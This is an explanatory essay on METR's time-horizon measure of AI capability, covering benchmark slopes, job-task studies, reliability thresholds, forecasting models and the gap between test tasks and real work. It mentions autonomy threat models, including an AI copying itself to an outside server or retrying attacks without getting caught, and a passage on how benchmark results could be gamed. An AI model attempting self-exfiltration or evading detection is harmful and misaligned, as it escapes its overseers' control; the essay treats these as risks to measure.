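Before computing a horizon, they checked whether longer questions were harder for models. On METR's own tasks, the slope is about 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. They treated a slope below 0.25, where a doubling raises the odds of failure by less than 28%, as too weak for a horizon to mean much. They left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half the models on it had slopes below 0.25.

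As human completion time rose, models' success rates fell much more steeply on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, than on METR's own tasks. The human times were rough estimates, since Kwa assumed eight, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems based on personal experience of preparing for job interviews. METR calculates that hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones for the slope to match its own tasks, and considers this unlikely. It attributes the steeper slope to hard contest problems being harder in ways other than length. Completion time may therefore be a proxy for something else, such as how much insight a problem needs. In mathematics contests, the slope was consistent between weaker and stronger models.

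GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions that require graduate-level expertise. How long a question takes people seemed to matter a good deal for GPT-4 Turbo, which is fairly weak on this test, but little for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers most questions correctly, its remaining errors may have more to do with gaps in its knowledge or faulty questions than with how long the questions take people. METR warns that the time horizons of the best models can't be measured robustly in such cases.

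Length predicted models' success least well on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on those between 30 minutes and an hour. If that trend continued, its success rate would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. On another benchmark, LongVideoBench, models usually did slightly worse on clips of eight to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

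METR then tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the length of the relevant part lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that a question about a long film requires no more reasoning than one about a short clip, because either may depend on only a few moments.

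The video result is limited evidence against human time as a measure of difficulty, because METR had only the length of the videos, not the time people took to answer questions about them. Someone who can skip through a film may answer a question about it in a couple of minutes. METR says real human times might predict difficulty better, but it could find no such data. The result does rule out using a convenient substitute for human time without checking it. The price of freelance programming jobs failed a similar check.

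In early 2025, models' time horizons on two computer-use tests, OSWorld and the website-based WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning. They were one to three minutes, when the software horizon was about 100 minutes. This estimate assumes METR's slope of 0.6, because the public data gave only overall scores. Nobody had established that longer computer-use tasks were harder for models, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

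Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons but were about two years behind. If they kept doubling every four months, they would have grown 32-fold in the 20 months to November 2026, from about two minutes to about an hour. Epoch AI expected the best OSWorld scores to exceed 85% by the end of 2025, well above the human score of 73%. An individual weakness can therefore disappear quickly. But if software horizons grew equally fast, the ratio between the two would stay the same, and an evaluator who knew only the software figure would still overestimate the model's computer-use ability.

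Growth rates differ between domains too. The time horizon for contest mathematics doubled about every three months, while the distance that Tesla's self-driving software covered between human interventions doubled about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. This gives some support for using human time to track progress within a domain, but little for inferring a model's ability in one domain from its horizon in another.

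### Ordinary job tasks

METR noted that its benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) later tested a much broader range of work by asking experienced workers to judge AI answers to tasks from almost every kind of American job.

The study took its tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks each occupation involves. GPT-4 selected the 63% of tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, and most of the excluded tasks were physical. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of about 150 words each, with all the information needed for an answer. Five models answered each example in no more than 700 words. They came from a pool of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

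The judges had at least six months' experience in the occupation and did not know the answers came from AI. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it, where 7 or more meant the manager could use it without edits. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. The final data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples, drawn from 6,648 O\*NET tasks. The median estimated time was 2.75 hours.

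The judges found 60% of the answers usable without edits, and success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A task ten times longer had log-odds of success 0.27 lower, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from 60%. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data in the same way, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much. The curve for a single METR agent is steeper still, with a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length, or about 2 for each tenfold increase. Mixing strong and weak models probably flattened the refitted curve. That can't explain why the job-task curve is so flat, because Mertens and colleagues also fitted each of their models separately and got similarly shallow slopes.

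The table compares their overall curve with that of a METR-style agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6.

| Human time of the task | Job tasks, average of 41 models | Software tasks, agent with a four-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 77% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 6% |

A time horizon is almost meaningless on a curve this flat. Taken literally, the formula gives the job-task models a 50% horizon of 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. The second figure lies far outside the data, but the gap is this large because the slope is so flat. An employer who knows that a task takes a person one hour instead of ten can infer very little about whether a model can do it.

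The type of job matters more than the length of the task. Average success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, a bigger difference than a hundredfold change in task length would make. Longer tasks were significantly harder for the models in 11 of the 22 job families, but the data showed no clear relationship between length and success in the other 11, including legal work and healthcare.

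A flat slope also makes growth in horizons look dramatic. The length of task that the leading models could complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates. That is more than a twentyfold increase in a year, but success on a typical task rose by only eight to ten percentage points over the same period. If the curve had been as steep as a single METR agent's, the same improvement in log-odds would have lengthened the horizon by only about 50%. Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer to report the change in success rates.

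Models from 2025 outperformed those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks, with slopes of −0.28 and −0.27. Larger models outperformed smaller ones most on short tasks. All of these models are now more than a year old, and the study tested none as agents.

This result depends on the judges' estimates of the times, which they nearly always made after seeing the answers, and errors in those estimates would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference from METR. That seems too large, since METR's own estimates of task length had a typical error of about a factor of two. But judges guessing from a brief description could easily do worse than METR's staff, so error may explain part of the gap.

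The format of the test is probably more important. A task that takes someone three days usually involves gathering information, trying things and fixing what goes wrong. In this test, the question included the information, and the model only had to write about a page. A judge who reads that page for a few minutes may miss a mistake that would have surfaced on the second day of the work. Mertens and colleagues accept that their design excludes work with files, software or repeated conversations, and that the final answer may be an imperfect measure of how well someone has done the task.

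The results for computing jobs support this explanation. Their slope was −0.29, almost the same as the average, even though METR finds a strong effect in computing. If subject matter were the main reason for the disagreement, computing jobs should have looked more like METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues suspect the cause is the difference between METR's relatively deterministic tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, and open-ended tasks with many acceptable answers. A single flaw may matter less in open-ended work, since a manager may accept a memo with one weak paragraph but a program with one serious bug fails its test.

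Human completion time seems to predict success best when a model has to act over many steps and a single uncorrected error can ruin the result. Many feared kinds of autonomous harm are like this. For example, an AI that tries to copy itself to an outside server has to get the passwords, the network settings and the payment right. Writing a persuasive message or a plausible plan is closer to what Mertens and colleagues tested, and for that kind of work a short time horizon would offer little reassurance.

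### Tasks that no human has finished

Human completion time can't be used to predict anything about a task that no person can complete. METR already faces a mild form of this problem with tasks whose length it has to estimate, but everyone assumed that a suitable person could complete those tasks, and often someone involved in writing the task had a fair idea of how.

In its comparison of domains, METR used a formula that shows where the method fails. When only some people succeed at a task, the formula divides the time per attempt by the proportion who succeed, which gives the expected total time if one person after another tried until somebody succeeded. METR assumed a 10% success rate for the hardest question on a mathematics exam, so a 30-minute attempt would count as five hours.

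If nobody succeeds, the formula divides by a success rate of zero, and the failed attempts can give only a lower limit on the task's rating. If a hundred people each spend ten hours on a problem and all fail, the success rate is probably below 3%, so the rating should be at least about 330 hours. It could just as well be 3,000 or 300,000 hours, and METR would have paid for a thousand hours of work without finding out.

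A puzzle from cryptography shows how odd this question can become. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve came from a "seed" number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the leading theory that NSA employee Jerry Solinas had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People searched for the sentence but never found it.

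The joke-sentence theory was wrong. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) explains that the seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, and confirmed the solution by writing a program that reproduces the seeds. In *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Faridi (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model had found the solution in under 30 minutes. Faridi adds that the employee who posed the problem did not mention the theory, so the model began without the false lead that had misdirected people.

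It is hard to estimate how long this task takes in human hours. A programmer who happened to suspect drand48 and the clock could probably have written the search in a day. METR usually counts only successful attempts, so one lucky programmer would have made this a task of a few hours. Including all the time people spent on joke sentences would make the figure far larger, but nobody recorded that time. Before October 2026 there was no successful attempt to time. The hard part was thinking of the right idea, and how long that takes depends on who is looking and what they already believe.

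Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that uses chess strength to assign time horizons to chess programs. Programs from the early 1990s get horizons of hours or days, and modern ones get decades. Epoch AI thinks the modern figure is probably false, and notes that there is no evidence about how people play when they have that long to think. An ordinary player might be unable to beat a modern program even with unlimited time, in which case the program's ability can't be expressed as a number of hours of that player's work.

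Very large projects also have no human completion time, because nobody does them alone. Kwa points out in the January note that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace one employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do three years of work with no help. METR's data can't show which, because none of its tasks require the agent to deal with a person over several exchanges.

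This limit matters more as models improve. When models were weaker than skilled people at nearly everything, METR could always find someone to time on a task slightly too hard for a model. Now some of the most informative tasks are ones that no person has completed. If an agent broke into a well-defended network by a route that human attackers had looked for and missed, METR could place the task on its scale only by guessing how long those attackers would have needed to find the route.

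## Does each doubling of hours mark the same gain in ability?

On METR's software tasks, each doubling of hours marks roughly the same gain in ability. The one clear exception is that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AIs than two-minute ones. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds beyond about a day, because the suite that statisticians have studied has no task longer than 30 hours. This uncertainty does little to weaken the claim that AI has improved enormously, but it matters a lot for forecasts, where one assumption about future doublings can move a predicted date by two decades.

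### Ranks and equal steps

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. The numbers give only the order, and the gap in hardness between 9 and 10 is much larger than between 8 and 9. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same as a rise from 30 to 40. Hours have equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to call one task twice as long as another.

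METR's usual plot has a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height. Anyone who reads it as a chart of ability assumes that every doubling marks the same gain in ability.

In a December 2025 comment on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), and again in August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that AI capability has no good scale with equal steps. A player with twice another's chess rating isn't twice as good, and an IQ of zero wouldn't mean zero intelligence. A higher benchmark score probably means a better model, but the relation between the score and what we care about could be almost any rising curve. In some kinds of work any success would be a breakthrough, while in others all success rates below 99.9% are about equally useless.

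Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. Opus 4.5's time horizon, however, was about twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. Progress over the year therefore looks slow by pass rate but explosive in hours. Lewis doubts that a human engineer who passed 75% of the tasks would be three times as good as one who passed 65%.

A METR employee replied in the same discussion that the exponential trend comes mainly from two facts: the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, and the share that models pass has risen at a roughly steady rate. The spacing of tasks affects the percentage score but barely changes the horizon, so it isn't quite right to say that METR built the exponential into its choice of tasks. If a model passes every task up to eight hours and none longer, its horizon is about eight hours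 whether the suite has tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours or one for every hour from 1 to 16, though it scores 80% on the first suite and 50% on the second. The trend therefore reflects real growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, but it doesn't establish whether ability has grown in the same way.

Hours are not proportional to ability in any ordinary sense. Cotra gives horizons of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If ability were proportional to hours, those months would have added more ability than the whole previous history of computing. Counting in doublings seems more plausible, because the increase is then about one and a quarter doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. But it seems more plausible only because it is closer to our intuitions, and we have little else to check the scale against.

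The best reply to Lewis is that hours mean something even if "ability" doesn't. An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds half the time at work that takes a person a full working day, and a company or regulator can care about that without a theory of intelligence. One of the METR researchers who built the suite adds that time naturally grows exponentially with complexity. Getting groceries consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back, and if each more complex task consists of several simpler ones, task length multiplies with each level of complexity.

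That supports using the unit, but it doesn't make every doubling equally valuable. The same researcher says that someone using an agent with twice the horizon steps in half as often, but has more code to read and a more complicated failure to resolve each time. On tasks much longer than the agent's horizon, a doubling might make the work only about 1.2 times as fast.

Whether each doubling marks the same gain in ability matters little for checking if an AI has passed a danger line of, say, 100 hours, because that requires only that the scale rank AIs correctly. Predicting when an AI will pass the line requires doublings to keep arriving at a predictable rate, which is more likely if each is about as hard to achieve as the last. METR's data can be used to partly check whether doublings are equally hard to achieve, but not whether they mark equal gains in general ability.

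### A curve from human time to AI difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian checked it using results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's formula makes the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ *t* with a curve *f* that the data could bend:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here αⱼ is the ability of AI *j*, and β sets how strongly difficulty lowers the odds. The curve *f* converts human time into AI difficulty. It is the same for every AI, and its slope can vary, but it never decreases. If *f* is a straight line, this is METR's formula, except that all AIs share one slope.

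A second version gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and lets similar tasks (a "family") deviate from the curve together. It also accounts for an AI's tendency to get the same result when it repeats a task. If runs were independent, the straight-line model would predict all passes or all failures in about 60% of the sets of runs. The actual share was 83%.

A flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks left out of the fitting. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four groups, and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in four ways, under three schemes for weighting the tasks. Both versions of the curve predicted better than the straight line under all 12 combinations of scoring method and weighting scheme. METR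 had earlier tried curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI, which leaves much less data per curve.

The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a tenfold increase in horizon is much easier in that range than elsewhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling adds only a fifth of a unit. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 then takes about 0.7 units of ability, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3. If developers add one unit of ability every four months, the first tenfold increase takes less than three months and the second takes about 13. On METR's plot, progress would seem fast at first and then slow sharply, even though developers had improved their models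 at a constant rate.

Nguyen and Fithian don't say why the curve is flat there. Perhaps people spend much of their time on such short tasks reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which would make a task longer without making it harder for an AI. Errors in the human times could also make the curve look flatter. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR measured the times well and that its tasks are representative, and they test only how the times relate to difficulty.

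The correction changes little for today's leading models, for which the straight and bent versions nearly coincide. Most of the improvement in prediction comes from AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Extrapolating past the end of the data is more worrying. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks, once METR adds them, should continue the straight line. The curve could flatten again or steepen, and the usual checks on a straight-line model would not detect it.

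### Why ability scores without hours look the same

The formula also gives each AI an ability score, α, that doesn't involve hours. Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these scores to match METR's scale as closely as possible, then plotted them in place of time horizons. The result was almost identical to METR's plot, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly closer to METR's figures than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons were.

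The algebra explains part of this. In the straight-line model, the logarithm of the 50% horizon is α/β, so the horizon is the ability score on a different scale. In the curved model, α/β is a difficulty, and one has to invert *f* to get the corresponding human time. Skipping the inversion gives a number very close to METR's.

The two models also have to agree on α, and they would not have if the curve had been more crooked. They agree because an AI's ability score depends on its results on every task, from one second to 30 hours. The flat stretch covers only about four of the nearly 17 doublings in that range, so fitting a straight line through it describes those tasks poorly but barely changes the overall score.

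METR's plot is probably best read as a chart of ability scores with the axis labeled in hours. Nguyen and Fithian say that if *f* isn't straight, METR's numbers shouldn't be called time horizons, though they may still be good measures of ability. *How to game the METR plot* also supports this reading, because it reproduces the familiar trend from each model's overall pass rate and the list of task lengths, without looking at which tasks the model had passed.

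With a shared slope of 0.6, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies an AI's odds of success on every task by 1.8. An agent that goes from a four-hour horizon to an eight-hour one improves from 50% to 65% on four-hour tasks and from 12% to 20% on 40-hour tasks. These gains are equal only in that the odds of passing tasks in this suite rise by the same factor. Lewis would fairly object that this doesn't show equal gains in software engineering ability, let alone in overall capability.

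### How much rests on a few tasks

The doublings measured in 2025 rest on very little data. The best models' horizons went from about one hour to more than four that year, but *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks with human times between one and four hours. It argues that the AI safety community concluded far too much from these tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks that take humans one to two hours, so one would expect its 50% horizon to be above an hour. METR estimated 59 minutes because the model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the fitted curve down. That range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on such material because it could help attackers. If so, the apparent steep rise in difficulty between one and four hours was mostly due to the change in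 subject matter.

The post's title refers to how easily a developer could exploit this. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a company could train on similar problems, perhaps without having the plot in mind, and passing one or two more tasks would noticeably raise its model's horizon. In METR's defense, a commenter noted that the case for exponential growth rests on a six-year trend and on similar trends in other data sets. That is good evidence about the long run but weaker evidence about the exact pace in 2025, which people were arguing over.

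In March 2026, after finding a mistake in its code that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%, METR tested its modeling choices by refitting the data with about ten other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Using a single slope for all AIs best predicted results on unseen task families, so Nguyen and Fithian adopted that version as their baseline.

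In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, including some it had really failed. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved its record. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

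Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a few RE-Bench problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. The lower estimate is still within the published confidence interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. But a 40% cut is about three quarters of a doubling, so a difference of that size between two models means little.

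### Reliability of 80% and 99%

Many uses of AI need a success rate above 50%, and horizons are even less certain at higher reliability. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates two possible meanings of an "80% horizon". The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which the AI completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

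The task length at which an AI has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty is longer than the length at which it passes 80% of all tasks, because harder tasks lower the overall pass rate more than easier ones raise it. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on a two-hour task of average difficulty, but half of all two-hour tasks are easier by two units of log-odds and half are harder by the same amount. Its chance is about 97% on the easier half and 35% on the harder half, so it passes 66% of two-hour tasks overall. The length at which it passes 80% of tasks is therefore shorter than two hours. At 50%, the two effects cancel and the definitions agree.

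Moss estimated that METR's figures for 80% success were about ten times too high. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported 15 minutes, while Moss's marginal figure was 0.8 minutes.

Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including hard ones, so its figure is already close to the marginal kind. Moss conceded that it had been wrong to describe METR's method as measuring the typical case. Barry had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent AIs were about twice as long as METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which would exaggerate the spread. Barry's explanation seems more likely. Even so, competent statisticians using largely the same data have arrived at 80% horizons that differ by a factor of ten or more.

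The 80% horizon isn't an independent check on the 50% horizon either. METR derives both from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. In the January 2026 note, METR's Kwa says that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This may explain why Opus 4.6 jumped ahead on the 50% plot but stayed on the existing trend line at 80%, as a commenter noticed under the early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons*.

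Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, more than the 228 in METR's whole suite. With 30 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 99% would pass all of them about three times in four, and a model at 97% would do so about two times in five, so a perfect score would barely distinguish them. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

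Reading the 99% horizon off the fitted curve doesn't help, because it depends on the part of the curve with the least evidence. One of METR's alternative curves assumes that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. That small change lowers the 99% horizon from 71 seconds to 32 for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6.

Low reliability also matters for autonomy risk, because an AI that can try something many times without getting caught needs only a modest chance of success each time. According to the formula, the same four-hour agent has a 10% horizon of about 51 hours, longer than any task in the suite used to produce the published curves.

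### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss also asked what the data imply about future growth, and fitted four shapes to the rise in ability over time. They were a straight line (which means exponential growth in hours), a quadratic curve that speeds up, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted the data available in February 2026 about equally well. Their average predictions for the 50% horizon were far apart:

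| Trend | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Kwa objected that including models back to 2019 would rule out some of these shapes, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. Moss added the older models and still found that the four shapes fit about equally well. Moss included the 125-year row as a possible requirement for an AI that could take over all of a company's programming.

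The choice of starting date has a similar effect. *METR Time Horizons* compares the old seven-month doubling time with one of about 3.5 months for models since 2024. Its author guessed that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Judging by press accounts of METR's November 2026 results, growth had not slowed yet.

### Must horizons shoot to infinity?

Some forecasters expect AI's time horizon to start growing faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, set out the argument in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Eventually some AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, which will make its horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so at some point before then the horizon has to grow faster than any exponential.

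Kwa calls this a good argument, but an AI could outperform people at every task length without succeeding half the time at every length. People fail at most very ambitious projects, so an AI could beat them at hundred-year projects with a success rate of 5%, and its 50% horizon would still be finite. The argument works better for a horizon defined by comparison with people's own success rates than for the one METR publishes. The AI Futures Project itself says the matter is confusing and depends on how one interprets horizons.

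A more practical reason to expect acceleration is that a worker who can plan a one-month project and recover from mistakes along the way may already have most of what a two-month project requires. Difficulty for AI would then hardly rise with length past a certain point, as in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found at 2 to 30 minutes, and steady gains in ability would produce explosive growth in hours. But months-long projects usually involve working with other people, which METR's tasks leave out. That could make the curve steeper and growth in horizons slower.

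The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Roughly, it says how much harder each doubling is than the one before. A value of 1 gives an ordinary exponential, and a value of 0.9 makes each doubling 10% easier than the last. The real model counts the effort in computing power and better algorithms, but a simple version in calendar time shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and the next doubling takes four months:

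| Growth factor | Six doublings (15 months of work) | Twelve doublings (82 years of work) | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 31 months | 86 months | Never |
| 1 | 24 months | 48 months | Never |
| 0.9 | 19 months | 29 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 15 months | 19 months | 20 months |

Over the first three doublings, factors of 1 and 0.9 differ by little more than a month. An error of a factor of two in one model's horizon, which is common, is worth four months. So the plot can't settle the value any time soon, even though the long-range forecast depends on it almost entirely. In the full model, METR's Kwa found, changing this one parameter moves the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. (An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

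### What the forecasters use now

Kwa responded by building a forecast that doesn't use time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) directly estimates the fraction of AI research tasks that machines can do, using eight parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa wrote that the time horizon is probably "too poorly defined" to determine the growth factor.

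This doesn't remove the conversion problem. The simpler model has to assume how much more efficient AI must become to go from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%. Kwa's range runs from about 4.5-fold to nearly 70-fold, and this is one of the two assumptions that change the date most. But these are guesses about research work itself, which surveys and experiments at AI companies can check, and the dates are far less sensitive to them.

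The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction. In December 2025 it called METR's suite the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs. By the following August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on horizons had "huge weaknesses". They said that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about the growth factor.

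They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's version starts at a twofold speedup and assumes that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. The group found it mildly encouraging that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and company revenue were surprisingly close. Kokotajlo's overall median for the arrival of an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

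Less than three months later, the group moved its forecast dates earlier again. In their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is more demanding than an automated coder because a company would have to prefer relying on AI researchers alone to relying on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

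The largest single reason was a METR report that was not about time horizons. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model from August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They then made five simple extrapolations, none using time horizons, from measures such as research judgment and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do.

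## Do hours on test tasks carry over to hours of real work?

Hours on test tasks do not carry over one for one to hours of real work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them, while the leading models' 50% horizon on METR's tests was about a work week. Agents do worse at real work partly because it is messier, but the two settings also differ in whose hours are counted and what qualifies as success. Some of the researchers' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Nobody has measured these differences well enough to say how much of the gap each explains.

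### What test tasks leave out

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR's hope for an "omnibenchmark", a way to measure almost any model on almost any task in units of human time. For that to work, an hour of test tasks has to be roughly equivalent to an hour of real work.

METR's software tasks come with a written goal, the files the agent needs, and a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. In real work, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a new model has become worse at arithmetic. The cause may be a change that a colleague made last week and mentioned only in conversation, or the drop may be due to chance, with nothing to find. No program can check the answer, so an agent that stops at the first plausible explanation will appear to have finished.

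To measure this messiness, Kwa and colleagues in 2025 listed 16 features that make work messy, such as surroundings that change while the agent works, irreversible mistakes, and opponents who exploit poor play. They gave each of METR's longer tasks one point for every feature it had. The average was 3.2 points, and no task scored above eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

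Among tasks of similar length, each additional messy feature lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points. At that rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on a typical METR task would succeed less than a fifth of the time on a task with four more messy features.

Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, though. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth, which is reassuring for anyone who uses the trend. But even the messiest task in the suite was tidier than writing a paper, so the comparison doesn't cover the kind of work forecasters care about most.

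The gap may also widen with training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that AI companies train their models on tasks like METR's, and the gains from this training may not carry over to work that nobody can turn into a training exercise.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Even within software, automated checks can disagree with the people who have to work with the code. METR notes on its results page that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The evidence comes from *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, an August 2025 METR study that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects.

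The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it met their standard for merging into the project without changes. It typically lacked its own tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. When the code passed the maintainers' tests, METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix the remaining problems, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take to do the whole task. The agent's work might therefore still have saved someone an hour.

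That sample was tiny, and the model is now old. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports a larger study with models released up to late 2025. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed human solutions that the projects had accepted, without knowing which ones these were, and approved only 68% of them. The estimate of "about half" already allows for this inconsistency.

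These rejection rates would change a time horizon drastically. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would have only half its work accepted, and 50% horizons would shrink to almost nothing. The human engineers, with 68% of their work accepted, would have no 80% horizon, even though their code was good enough to use. Contributors can normally fix what a maintainer dislikes, but the agents in this study had no chance to reply. One round of review is therefore probably too harsh a test, though automatic scoring is too lenient.

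### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports on tasks that staff gave coding agents in their everyday work, so nobody picked the tasks to make a good test. The data cover everyone in the company's research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

An AI classifier looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would take. These times are estimates because the researchers delegated the work instead of timing themselves doing it. The September graphs leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

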